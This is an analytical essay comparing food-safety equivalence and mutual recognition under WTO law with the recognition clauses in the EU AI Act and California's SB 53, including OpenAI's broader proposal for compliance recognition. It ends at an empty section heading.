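# Food-safety equivalence and mutual recognition as models for interoperable AI regulation

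## What equivalence and mutual recognition mean in trade law

Equivalence and mutual recognition are legal devices that let a product made or tested under one country's safety rules enter another country with different rules. Under equivalence, the importing country accepts different rules because they achieve the level of protection it requires. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's rules or, more often, each other's test results. Trade law developed both for physical goods. Governments now writing separate laws for artificial intelligence face a similar problem, since one developer may have to satisfy many regulators. The EU's AI Act already contains recognition provisions.

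A food-safety rule can obstruct trade unintentionally. A dairy that sells to ten countries with ten pasteurisation rules needs ten processes, or at least ten sets of tests, and a small exporter may decide that some of those markets aren't worth the trouble. Marceau and Trachtman (2014), in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation*, attribute this cost to rules that differ from those in the exporter's home market, and they concede that it is sometimes hard to tell a protectionist rule from a good-faith one that happens to restrict trade. Course material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) describes a needless health restriction as a very effective protectionist device because its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge.

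The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade treaties, addresses this problem for food, animals and plants in its *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, which took effect in 1995. Marceau and Trachtman recount that an earlier code on product standards, signed by 43 governments in 1979, had failed to stop technical restrictions from disrupting farm trade. Under the SPS Agreement, each member may choose its own level of health protection, but it must base its measures on science and a risk assessment, and may not restrict trade more than that level requires. Article 3 encourages members to harmonise, meaning to adopt identical rules, usually by following an international standard. Article 4 covers cases where the rules remain different.

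### What Article 4 requires

Under Article 4.1, members "shall accept" other members' measures as equivalent, "even if these measures differ from their own", provided the exporting member "objectively demonstrates" that its measures achieve the importing member's "appropriate level" of protection. This is the level of safety a country sets for itself, as distinct from the measures it uses to achieve it.

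Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, call the duty in Article 4.1 an obligation of result: once the exporter has made its case, the importer has to grant equivalence. But because the wording is conditional, the importer may refuse until then, and they think this amounts to a broad right of refusal. They read the duty as covering individual measures, such as a heat treatment, and not a country's whole food-safety system. Members may recognise whole systems, but Article 4.1 doesn't oblige them to.

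In 2001 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted a decision on how an exporter can demonstrate equivalence "objectively". It revised the decision in 2004, and the text is in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018). The exporter supplies scientific and technical information and, on request, gives the importer's inspectors reasonable access. The importer should explain the purpose of its measure, identify the risk, indicate the level of protection it is aiming for and provide the risk assessment behind the measure. It must respond promptly, normally within six months. If it has long imported the product, it should move faster, because it already knows the exporter's authorities and how they work.

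Two regulators can still disagree because they use different metrics or give different weight to the same study. Delev and Greaves Siew think a WTO dispute panel could probably ask only whether the importer had judged the evidence in good faith.

Enforcement poses a harder evidential problem. *United States – Certain Measures Affecting Imports of Poultry from China* (Regan 2012) discusses a dispute over a US budget provision that stopped officials from clearing Chinese poultry for import for about six months. Science can answer whether salmonella is dangerous to humans, and that answer will hold for a long time, but how well China enforces its poultry rules depends on its institutions at a given time. The answer can change within a couple of years, and no international standard can supply it. An exporter can fairly easily show that its heat treatment kills the same bacteria, but it is much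 harder to show that its inspectors turn up and do their work. An importer that doubts the inspections has a reason to refuse even when the two countries' rules match.

The importing country chooses the level of protection that an exporter's measures must meet. According to *Quarantine and Market Access* (2000), a volume of conference proceedings, the country needs no scientific basis for that level and doesn't have to put a number on it. Governments tend to use words like "conservative"; Australia once described its level to a WTO panel as "very conservative". A country should, however, bear in mind the aim of minimising harm to trade, and it may not set arbitrarily different levels for comparable risks if the result is discrimination or disguised protectionism. The level also may not be so vague that nobody can apply the agreement. If a country has not stated its level precisely, committee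 guidelines that the WTO adopted in 2000 allow others to infer it from the measures in force. Even so, an exporter will struggle to know whether its measures meet a level described as "very conservative".

Article 4.2 adds a second route, the negotiated agreement. On request, members must enter consultations "with the aim of achieving" agreements on equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew conclude that an importer may hold the consultations and then decline to sign. They suggest it might do so because an agreement with one exporter makes it harder to refuse others. The SPS Agreement forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar conditions, so an importer that has recognised country A needs a legitimate reason to turn down country B if B brings as much evidence. This may be part of why members have granted equivalence so rarely.

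### The stated level or the achieved level

An importer's own measures may fall short of the level of protection it says it wants. Article 4.1 leaves open whether the exporter must then reach the stated level or only the level those measures achieve, and the answer can decide a case.

In October 1995, Canada complained about an Australian quarantine rule that prohibited imports of Canadian salmon, according to a library summary of the WTO's *Australia* report. Australia lost before the WTO's appeal tribunal, the Appellate Body, in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998), and Taylor's article on the aftermath dates the end of the ban to July 1999. In a passage that Marceau and Trachtman quote at length, the tribunal distinguished the level of protection, which is an objective, from the measure, which is an instrument for reaching it. One cannot simply infer the level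 from the measure, since that would assume that the measure always works. The tribunal was interpreting Article 5.6, which bars needlessly restrictive measures, rather than Article 4, but the distinction carries over because both articles use the same phrase for the level of protection.

Suppose an importing country states a target of 1 illness per million servings of milk. Its own pasteurisation rule achieves 3, and an exporter using a different heat treatment achieves 2.

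If the benchmark is the stated level of 1, the exporter's 2 is worse, so the importer may refuse. If the benchmark is the 3 that the importer's own measure achieves, the exporter's 2 is better, so the importer must accept.

The argument for the stated level rests mostly on the treaty's text. Article 4.1 names only the importer's appropriate level of protection, and treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. If the level and the measure are different things, as the salmon ruling held, then the performance of the importer's own measure is irrelevant. The legal scholar Joanne Scott, whom Delev and Greaves Siew quote, pointed out that on this reading an exporter could protect people as well as the importer does, or better, and still be turned away. In the example, the importer's consumers would keep drinking domestic milk at 3 illnesses per million while the safer foreign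 milk was kept out.

Delev and Greaves Siew prefer to compare the exporter's measures with the level of protection the importer's own measures achieve, rather than the level the importer states as its target. They argue that the SPS Agreement exists to reduce the harm that health measures do to trade, and that an importer free to hold foreigners to a target it misses itself could choose that target to keep them out. They also cite the negotiating record, in which the European Communities, the Nordic countries and Japan all favoured comparison with the achieved level, and the penultimate draft of Article 4 reflected this. The 2004 text of the WTO committee's decision also supports this reading. Under that text, importers should make the same comparison and address any gap between their achieved and stated levels separately.

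The achieved-level reading seems better because the words "even if these measures differ" imply that identical measures would normally count as equivalent. On the stated-level reading they might not. An exporter that copied the importer's pasteurisation rule word for word, and enforced it equally well, would also score 3 and also fail, which is a strange result for a rule about equivalence. The committee's decision is weaker support, because a WTO panel held in the Chinese poultry case that it does not determine the scope of Article 4, so its legal weight is unclear. The question was still open when Delev and Greaves Siew wrote.

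The importer's own rule can also do better than its target. Suppose the target is still 1, but the importer's rule achieves 0.5 and the exporter's achieves 0.8. A strict comparison with the importer's rule would then exclude an exporter that beats the only target the importer ever announced. To deal with both cases, Regan proposes using the stated level or the achieved level, whichever is less protective. The importer then gets at least as much protection as it has now in the first case, and everything it claimed to want in the second. He argued this for Article 5.6, but the reasoning seems to work just as well for Article 4. His more basic objection is that sensible regulators compare the costs and benefits of the measures they have available, rather than choosing a level of risk first and then looking for a measure. If he is right, a gap between what a country states and what it achieves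 is not unusual, and the dispute over the benchmark could come up almost anywhere.

### Five ways to accept foreign milk

People use "recognition" loosely for several arrangements that require quite different things of the importing country. The differences can be illustrated with an importing country that requires dairies to heat milk to a set temperature for a set time.

| Arrangement | What happens to the milk | Whose rule it meets |
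|---|---|---|
| Harmonisation | Both countries adopt the same temperature and time, usually from an international standard | The common rule |
| Equivalence | The exporter heats milk less but for longer, shows that this reaches the importer's level of protection, and the importer accepts it | The exporter's |
| Mutual recognition of rules | Each country admits milk that is lawful in the other, without a fresh demonstration for each measure | The exporter's |
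| Mutual recognition of test results | A laboratory in the exporting country checks the milk against the importer's rule, and the importer accepts the certificate; the same holds in the other direction | The importer's |
| Regulatory reliance | The importer's regulator uses the foreign regulator's inspection report in its own decision, and stays responsible for that decision | The importer's |

Regan, who gives the heat-treatment example of equivalence, points out that once the importing country accepts that the slower, cooler method works, it has no reason to stop dairies in any other country from using it. Judging a foreign certification system is different, because the importing country is then trusting particular governments and not others. Regan describes two versions of this. In one, a dairy in an untrusted country can still apply directly to the importing country for approval. In the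 other, which the United States used for poultry, the dairy cannot export at all until its government has won recognition, even if the dairy itself is clean. He doubts that Article 4 was meant to encourage the second version.

Mutual recognition of rules goes furthest. Under it, Marceau and Trachtman write, a foreign producer gains access simply on the basis of its home country's regulation. The EU reached this point with considerable help from courts that required recognition and legislation that first harmonised the essential requirements.

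Mutual recognition of test results is far more modest. It saves the dairy a second round of testing, but it doesn't help a dairy whose process breaks the importer's rule, because that rule still applies. Most of what the literature calls "mutual recognition agreements" are of this type. Delev and Greaves Siew define such agreements in terms of testing and certification, and add that they may extend to SPS measures.

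Equivalence under Article 4 does not have to be mutual. The SPS Agreement never mentions mutual recognition, and Regan thinks the omission is right. If the exporter's milk standard is strictly better than the importer's, the importer has to accept it and cannot lawfully demand that the exporter accept the importer's standard in return. The exporter can therefore claim equivalence under Article 4 without striking the kind of bargain that a mutual recognition agreement requires.

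### The TBT Agreement, and where AI rules fall

Most product rules do not concern food or disease, and these fall under another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). It covers technical regulations (mandatory rules on the characteristics of products or how producers make them), voluntary standards, and conformity assessment (the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets the requirements).

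The equivalence provision in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, Article 2.7, is weaker than Article 4 of the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures. Article 4 requires an importer to accept a foreign measure if the exporter objectively demonstrates that it is equivalent. Under Article 2.7, members must only give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's different regulations, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. Marceau and Trachtman call this obligation hortatory, although they expect that a tribunal would require the importer to consider the foreign rule flexibly and in good faith. An importer that does so and then refuses has probably complied.

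Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of other members' conformity assessment procedures whenever possible, even where the procedures differ, if they are satisfied that those procedures give the same assurance as their own. The two sides may first need to consult about whether the foreign testing bodies are competent. Article 6.3 encourages members to negotiate agreements on mutual recognition of test results but does not oblige them to conclude any.

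The TBT Agreement also does not explicitly require a risk assessment or a scientific basis. Its list of legitimate objectives is open, so a government can regulate for many more reasons than health. In a statement relevant to new technologies, reported by Marceau and Trachtman, the TBT committee said that members may find it useful to explore the equivalence of their standards as an interim measure while no international standard exists.

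The SPS Agreement would almost never cover a law on AI. The definitions in its Annex A limit it to measures against pests, diseases and contaminated food or feed, which excludes a rule about biased hiring software or about a chatbot that helps people write malware. But the definition depends on a measure's purpose, which is why the poultry panel could treat a budget provision as an SPS measure. A rule on software that screens food for toxins might therefore qualify.

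The TBT Agreement is the better fit, and governments already use it for some related technologies. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter in a book edited by Peng, Lin and Streinz, lists examples of draft rules that members have notified to the TBT committee, including rules on connected devices, drones and autonomous vehicles. By notifying these rules, members treat them as falling under the agreement. But these products are all goods. An AI model that runs in a data centre abroad and answers queries over the internet looks more like a service, and services come under a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. The chapter also describes the line between goods and services as increasingly blurred. So a rule on the AI inside a car probably falls under the TBT Agreement, while a rule on a chatbot may fall under neither the TBT Agreement nor the SPS Agreement.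 In both cases Article 4 could serve as a model for AI law, but an exporting country could not invoke it.

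## How equivalence and mutual recognition have worked in practice

WTO members have reported few recognitions of equivalence under Article 4 of the SPS Agreement. Delev and Greaves Siew searched the WTO's document archive in January 2024, twenty-nine years after the agreement took effect, and found eleven notifications of equivalence. The United States had filed eight, and the Dominican Republic, New Zealand and Panama one each. The WTO (2024) recorded only one equivalence notification in 2023, out of 1,994 SPS notifications of all kinds. By 2025 the annual total for all kinds had risen to 2,496, according to Food Safety News' *Overall SPS notices up but EU submissions fall* (2026).

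Delev and Greaves Siew also mention thirty-six recognition decisions since 1995, but only in their abstract, and they don't explain how that number relates to the eleven notifications. A member makes a recognition decision when it accepts another country's measures, and a notification is the notice of that decision it sends to the WTO's SPS Committee. The most likely explanation is that members didn't report many of their decisions, though one notice could also cover several. Lang (2023), in *Regulatory “Reliance” in Global Trade Governance*, writes that members lose little by failing to notify, and that the notices cover only a small proportion of actual practice.

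Even thirty-six looks too low. According to Lang, the US agency that inspects meat, poultry and egg products had approved plants in 17 countries in 2002 and in about 40 by 2023. If thirty-six were a full count, that increase of about 23 countries would make up nearly two-thirds of all recognition worldwide since 1995.

Disagreements over equivalence are more common than notifications. A member that objects to another's food-safety rule can raise a "specific trade concern" in the SPS Committee. Delev and Greaves Siew reviewed the 575 concerns raised by the end of 2023 and found that 57 of them, nearly 10%, dealt with equivalence. Their count is broad and includes cases where recognition came up only as a possible solution. Developing countries brought 23 of the 57 against developed countries, but China, the EU and the United States raised the most. The EU and the United States were also the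 most frequent targets.

When a member raises a concern, no one is obliged to settle it. One complaint, about import restrictions over mad cow disease, had come up 53 times since June 2004, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). The committee's agenda continues to grow, with 79 concerns on all subjects discussed in June 2026, up from 71 the previous November, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026). Litigation has done little to clarify Article 4. Of the 621 formal complaints filed at the WTO by January 2024, 53 concerned SPS issues, and very few of those touched on equivalence. The WTO's appeal tribunal has also had too few members to hear appeals since the end of 2019.

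### A right to refuse, or too much paperwork

Delev and Greaves Siew blame the treaty's structure for the thin record. They think it gives importing members a conditional right to refuse, which those members use mostly against countries whose regulators they don't trust. They cite the UK's Trade and Agriculture Commission, an advisory body, which observed in 2022 that importing members had so far acted as if they had such a right.

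The legal scholar M. A. Echols, quoted in the same source, offered a rival explanation, that Article 4 is "deceptively simple" and the rules around it are too complex to work, especially for poorer exporters. Several WTO members have also treated the problem as technical and asked for more guidance.

The SPS Committee issued its decision on equivalence in 2001, and by 2005 the international standards bodies for food, animal health and plant health had all produced their own guidelines. Notifications stayed rare. If paperwork were the main obstacle, this guidance should have helped, so the lack of change is evidence against Echols. It is weak evidence, because notifications are a poor measure of what regulators do.

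The structural explanation has a different weakness. Importers had the same right to refuse in 2002 as in 2023, so that right alone cannot explain why the United States accepted so many more countries by then. Delev and Greaves Siew could reply that trust had grown, which is probably true, but then whatever produced the trust would explain most of the change. The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to, because an importer that is free to refuse can also ask for another set of documents, and the exporter cannot easily tell whether the regulator is being careful or is reluctant to accept it.

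### How recognition grew outside the treaty procedure

US law allows imports of meat, poultry and egg products only from countries whose inspection systems the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, has accepted as equivalent. In the 1980s FSIS relied heavily on its own inspections and tests abroad, and Lang reports that it stationed officials in only eight foreign jurisdictions.

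In the 1990s, regulators in the main food markets adopted a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). A producer identifies the points at which contamination could occur, sets controls at each of them and monitors the results. The regulator then mainly oversees the producer's plan. Lang thinks this helped equivalence because food-safety systems in different countries became more alike, and because regulators who had learned to judge a company's controls from a distance could judge a foreign government's controls in much the same way.

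Lang cites work by Murano and colleagues, who found that many exporting countries had adopted HACCP because the United States required it at home and expected equivalent protection from abroad. Part of the growth was therefore harmonisation. The rise to 40 countries also needs careful interpretation because the starting point was a ban. Lang thinks rigid requirements of this kind are probably best understood as an impediment to trade.

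An assessment begins when a foreign government asks for one. The government sends FSIS its food laws, inspection results, enforcement records, and details of its residue controls and its laboratories' sampling and testing methods. FSIS staff compare these with the US system. They care at least as much about whether the foreign regulator could detect and contain an outbreak as about whether its rules resemble American ones.

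Auditors then visit government offices, exporting plants and laboratories to check whether the system works as documented. If they aren't satisfied, the exporting government may have to change its procedures. The process often takes years, and more than fifty requests were pending in August 2023.

After the US accepts a country's food-safety system as equivalent, shipments from that country still need certificates, and US inspectors re-inspect and test products at the port of entry. FSIS also reviews each country's performance periodically and uses the results to decide how often and how thoroughly to audit it.

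The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other foods, uses a lighter process called systems recognition. It signed arrangements with its counterparts in New Zealand in 2012, Canada in 2016 and Australia in 2017. These are reciprocal and non-binding, and a country does not need one to export food to the United States. Each regulator first studies the other's system on paper and on site. If both are satisfied, they can spend less effort checking each other's food. Under guidance from 2022, FDA staff give low priority to inspecting plants in the three countries unless they have a specific reason to go.

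The FDA keeps this separate from equivalence, and it has made only one equivalence determination, for European shellfish. The United States and the EU each made its own decision at about the same time. These decisions gave Spain and the Netherlands access to the US market and two US states access to the EU market.

Governments have also settled equivalence in letters attached to trade deals. In December 2006 Panama agreed to treat the US inspection system for meat and poultry as equivalent to its own and to stop requiring separate approval for each American plant. The letters, published by the International Trade Administration (2023), quote the SPS Committee's guidance that past trade lets an importer "develop confidence" in an exporter's regulators. The United States obtained similar letters from Colombia and Peru. A large exporter negotiating a whole trade agreement has much more leverage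 than a small one filling in a questionnaire, so these letters are weak evidence of how easily Panama could have won US recognition of its own system.

### What makes recognition hard to sustain

Lang describes four difficulties with these arrangements, starting with cost. Even a large, well-funded importing regulator can maintain only a limited number of close relationships with foreign counterparts. Exporters face different questions, timetables and measures in each market, and for many the expense outweighs an uncertain commercial gain.

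Regulators also lack an agreed method for judging equivalence. They agree that they should compare outcomes, but not on which outcomes matter most, how to measure an inspectorate's effectiveness or how close two systems have to be. Exporters complain that large importers give too much weight to small differences in wording. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, is still working on a common approach. In 2025 a committee of the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, noted the importance of that work, according to the *2025 committee reports* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT).

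Discrimination is harder to prove, because regulators have legitimate reasons to prefer partners they already know. Lang notes that almost all the countries FSIS has accepted are in Europe or the Americas, with one in Africa and one in the Middle East. That could reflect favouritism, the cost of applying or the location of exporting meat industries. The list alone isn't enough to tell which.

The US–China poultry dispute is a clearer case of political interference. Lang traces it to May 2006, when Congress moved to stop the Department of Agriculture from spending money to implement an equivalence decision for Chinese poultry. China complained to the WTO over a later budget provision and won in 2010. Congress may have had honest doubts about Chinese enforcement, and Regan argued that no scientific study of salmonella could have answered them. But Congress cut off the process through which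 US officials could have investigated those doubts.

Equivalence decisions can also go out of date, because food-safety systems change. Each side needs advance notice of the other's new rules, and someone has to check whether protection has weakened. This takes staff and money that even FSIS has to ration. Lang adds that importers and exporters both have strong incentives not to disrupt an established supply chain. A regulator may therefore be slow to withdraw recognition that it would no longer grant.

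### Three mutual recognition agreements

Australia and New Zealand have gone further with mutual recognition than almost any other pair of countries. Under their 1996 Trans-Tasman arrangement, goods that can legally be sold in one country can generally be sold in the other. *Future trade with the EU* (Wright and Webb, 2018), a briefing for the UK parliament, cites an OECD study that found no other mutual recognition arrangement with common rules, except those based on EU law.

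The two countries also align much of their food law and cooperate on risk assessment, so recognition only has to cover the remaining differences. Delev and Greaves Siew credit the arrangement with less duplicate testing and better market access, though they give no figures. They present it mainly as an example of regulatory trust, but it could equally show what similar rules make possible. One pair of neighbours is not enough to distinguish the effects of trust from those of similar rules.

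The EU and the United States reached a more modest agreement in 1998, which left both sides' rules unchanged and covered only conformity assessment. Negotiators had started with eleven areas and ended with six.

Wright and Webb report that two of the six were in operation by 2018. The ones for telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) had operated since 2000. The one for recreational boats had operated from 2000 to 2006. Those for electrical safety, medical devices and pharmaceuticals had never started. In 2017, however, almost twenty years after the original agreement, the two sides made a new deal to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. They planned to bring it fully into force in 2019, and expected that settling which medicines it would cover might take until 2022.

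A domestic agency's willingness to give up control seems to have mattered at least as much to mutual recognition as whether laboratories could test for compliance. The telecoms and pharmaceutical sectors fit a pattern in which recognition works where a laboratory can measure compliance and fails where somebody has to judge a factory or an inspectorate. Electrical safety does not fit, because laboratories routinely test electrical products, yet European laboratories still had to go through the procedures of the US workplace safety regulator.

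In 2004, the European Commission concluded that agreements covering conformity assessment without aligning the rules had been "difficult to negotiate and even more difficult to implement". It saw no point in starting new ones and wanted future agreements to begin from clearly equivalent rules. An EU–US agreement on marine equipment from the same year followed that approach, using International Maritime Organization standards.

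Switzerland's agreement with the EU seemed to satisfy the Commission's test. It has twenty sectoral chapters, and Wright and Webb describe it as the widest and most ambitious agreement of its kind. It works because Switzerland has largely adopted EU product rules, so it is less mutual than its name suggests. Switzerland also admits many goods simply because they are lawful in the EU, but the EU does not do the same for Swiss goods.

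The agreement is also static, so whenever the EU changes a relevant law, EU officials have to assess the amended Swiss law again and a joint committee has to update the chapter. The same applies when the EU passes a new product law, including one on AI.

In May 2021 this procedure failed for medical devices. A new EU regulation on devices began to apply on 26 May, and Switzerland had rewritten its law to match. But the EU declined to update the chapter because the two sides disagreed about a broader treaty on how Switzerland should follow EU law and settle disputes. Switzerland abandoned the talks on that treaty the same day. Swiss device makers immediately lost their simplified access to the EU market and had to appoint representatives there and relabel their products.

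In December 2024, EU and Swiss negotiators finished a new package of agreements. Under it, the EU would update the recognition agreement, including for medical devices, and in return Switzerland would keep its rules in line with EU law in the areas covered. Coverage will return only when both sides have ratified the package, which in Switzerland requires parliament's approval and very probably a popular vote.

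### When recognition has succeeded

Similar rules helped in nearly every successful case. Australia and New Zealand aligned their food law, Switzerland copied EU product law, and HACCP gave meat inspectors in many countries a common method. The main exception is EU–US telecoms testing, where the two sides kept different rules. But laboratories there only have to apply the other side's rules correctly, so nobody has to decide whether the two sides' rules protect people equally well.

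Importing regulators were also more willing to rely on foreign regulators when they could keep checking. FSIS audits a country before approving it and re-inspects afterwards, and the FDA can resume inspections in a partner country whenever it sees a reason. Lang counts this reversibility among the attractions of such arrangements, because a regulator risks less by trusting a foreign counterpart if it can reverse the decision later. Reversibility is a drawback for exporters, because a company that relies on recognition can lose access to a market even if its product hasn't changed, as Swiss device makers found.

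Politics disrupted recognition even where the rules were technically similar. The Swiss case is the stronger evidence because the rules matched and the two sides had years of experience with each other, whereas Congress could at least point to doubts about Chinese inspections. The Swiss package of 2024 tries to solve part of the problem by making updates routine, but it requires Switzerland to give up its freedom to write different rules. Article 4, by contrast, was meant to let countries trade while keeping their own rules.

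## Where AI law already recognises other jurisdictions' rules or tests

AI law has only a few recognition clauses so far, and they are narrow. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets foreign organisations test products for the EU market, but only against EU requirements. California accepts a US federal rule in place of its own, but only for one duty.

### Foreign assessors under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software or AI that acts as a safety component in a lift. Before selling one, the provider must show that it meets EU requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For some systems, this requires an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has designated for the work.

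The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 39*, also allows assessors from outside the EU to do this work. The EU must have an agreement with the assessor's home country, and the assessor must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". "Equivalent" here refers to the assessor's own organisation, including its competence and independence. A Canadian assessor authorised under Article 39 would check a Canadian product against EU requirements, and a certificate of compliance with Canadian law would not count. The EU would be accepting the tester, as in the milk example, where a foreign laboratory applies the importer's rule.

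The European Commission's *Recital 127*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, contains the reasoning. It cites the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement and doesn't mention the SPS Agreement, which is natural for a provision about test results. Under the recital, the Commission should also "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements.

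Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the EU does not appear to have concluded any agreement that covers the Act. In 2023 the European Commission listed older agreements with seven partners: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. The sectors the OECD lists for these agreements are conventional goods such as electrical products, telecoms equipment and medicines. It would be hard for an assessor in one of the seven countries to argue that its existing agreement satisfies Article 39. The article refers only to "an agreement", but the recital refers to an agreement "to that extent", meaning one that provides for recognition of these particular assessments.

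### Which systems need an outside assessor

An agreement under Article 39 would help only companies whose high-risk systems need a notified body, and most categories of high-risk system don't need one. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which procedure applies to which system. The EU has since changed some of the details and all of the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI.

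| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
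| AI in machinery | Whoever the machinery law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A Toronto company that sells hiring software in Europe can therefore assess its own product in Toronto, but it must still meet every EU requirement. It gains nothing from Article 39, which could benefit mainly makers of regulated products and some biometrics firms.

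AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, object that this measures how dangerous the product was before AI was added. They also found that several of the procedures borrowed from product law include no audit of the provider's quality management. The Omnibus seems to fix the second problem by requiring a quality-management assessment for AI in these products. It also confirms that a manufacturer may skip the notified body if the product law allows this and the manufacturer has applied standards that cover all the AI requirements.

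The EU hasn't finished setting up its own assessors either, so a foreign government that wanted an Article 39 agreement today would be negotiating to join an incomplete system. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expected that countries might not begin designating them for AI until early 2027. Meanwhile, notified bodies for existing product laws may assess AI if national authorities have already checked certain aspects of their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

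The AI Act now contains a clause that resembles SPS equivalence, but it applies only between EU laws. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can set aside particular requirements of the Act where another EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. So EU lawmakers were willing to compare two sets of EU rules by the protection they give rather than by their wording.

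### Switzerland as a test case

The EU's recognition agreement with Switzerland is its widest, so it is the one most likely to be able to cover the AI Act. It does not currently cover the Act's high-risk requirements, because the Act became law after the EU had stopped updating the agreement.

In its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications told ministers that the interplay between the agreement and the AI Act mattered for Swiss business. One of its three options was to legislate in line with the Act. The office wrote that this could make it easier to sell Swiss products with AI components in the EU, but would mean a high level of regulation in Switzerland.

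The EU and Switzerland signed their updated mutual recognition agreement on 2 March 2026, as MedTech Europe reported in *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), but still have to ratify it. AI is not among its twenty product sectors. The Swiss Federal Council's factsheet, *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), doesn't mention the AI Act.

Switzerland will carry out its new duty to follow EU law in the areas covered through what the Federal Council calls the "equivalence method". Swiss law must achieve the result the EU act aims for, but need not copy its text. This is closer to Article 4 of the SPS Agreement than anything the AI Act offers to foreigners. It also requires more of Switzerland than Article 4 would, because the EU's chosen result becomes the standard for Swiss law generally, not only for the goods Switzerland exports.

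It is less clear whether the AI Act counts as an act "in the areas covered". The argument that it does is good for AI in a medical device, since the Act applies there alongside the device law. A stand-alone biometric system, however, falls under none of the treaty's twenty sectors. Machinery may be the easiest case. The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and obliges the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. Machinery is already one of the twenty sectors, so those requirements could reach Switzerland as ordinary machinery law, without agreement on whether the treaty covers the AI Act.

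### California's equivalence clause

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives them another way to meet that duty.

The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. Once a developer declares to the Office that it will use the designated document, it complies with the California duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard. A developer that then falls short of the federal standard breaks California law. The Office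 must revoke the designation if the document stops qualifying.

Oddly, a developer that had opted into designated federal guidance could face a California penalty for ignoring it, even though such guidance is normally not binding.

Under both California's clause and Article 4 of the SPS Agreement, a government accepts a different rule because it is protective enough. California's version avoids the dispute over stated and achieved levels of protection, since its only benchmark is what the section itself requires. But the clause is domestic, covers a single duty, and is unilateral, since the federal government promises nothing in return. The Office "may" designate a rule, whereas Article 4 uses "shall", so neither the federal government nor a developer can demand a designation.

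The Office does not appear to have designated anything so far, and it has had little to choose from. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers developments up to June 2026 and reports that the United States had no federal framework for frontier AI. A presidential order that June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models.

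### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had proposed a much broader form of recognition while SB 53 was still before the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or if they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. The Code is voluntary, and AI companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Lehane argued that this recognition would avoid duplication and that national bodies can do tests a state cannot, including those that need access to sensitive information. OpenAI (2025), in its own summary, warned of a "patchwork" of state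 rules.

CSIS found the same four measures in all nine frameworks: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The details differ, however. For example, unlike California's law, New York's has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

*The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a pseudonymous reply to OpenAI, argued that the proposal OpenAI called harmonisation was really substitution, because California would keep its law but lose the power to enforce it. It added that the Code is voluntary and requires less public disclosure than SB 53. Federal testing concentrates on national security, need not be public and isn't enforceable by the state.

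The point about the Code being voluntary is only half right, since the AI Act's duties bind a company whether or not it signs. CSIS lists publication, sometimes in redacted form, among the measures common to every framework, so the gap on disclosure may be one of degree. The objection about enforcement seems decisive, because Lehane asked California to accept a signature, while the clause in SB 53 depends on whether the developer has met the other standard. A food inspector who applied Lehane's principle would admit milk because the dairy had joined a scheme, without checking whether it had heated the milk.

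California adopted very little of OpenAI's proposal. The final law recognises only federal documents, so the Code cannot qualify however strict it is. A testing agreement with one company isn't obviously a "law, regulation, or guidance document" either. If California had agreed to recognise such agreements, the provision would have covered at least five developers by mid-2026, based on CSIS's report of federal agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

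### Would the EU Code count as equivalent?

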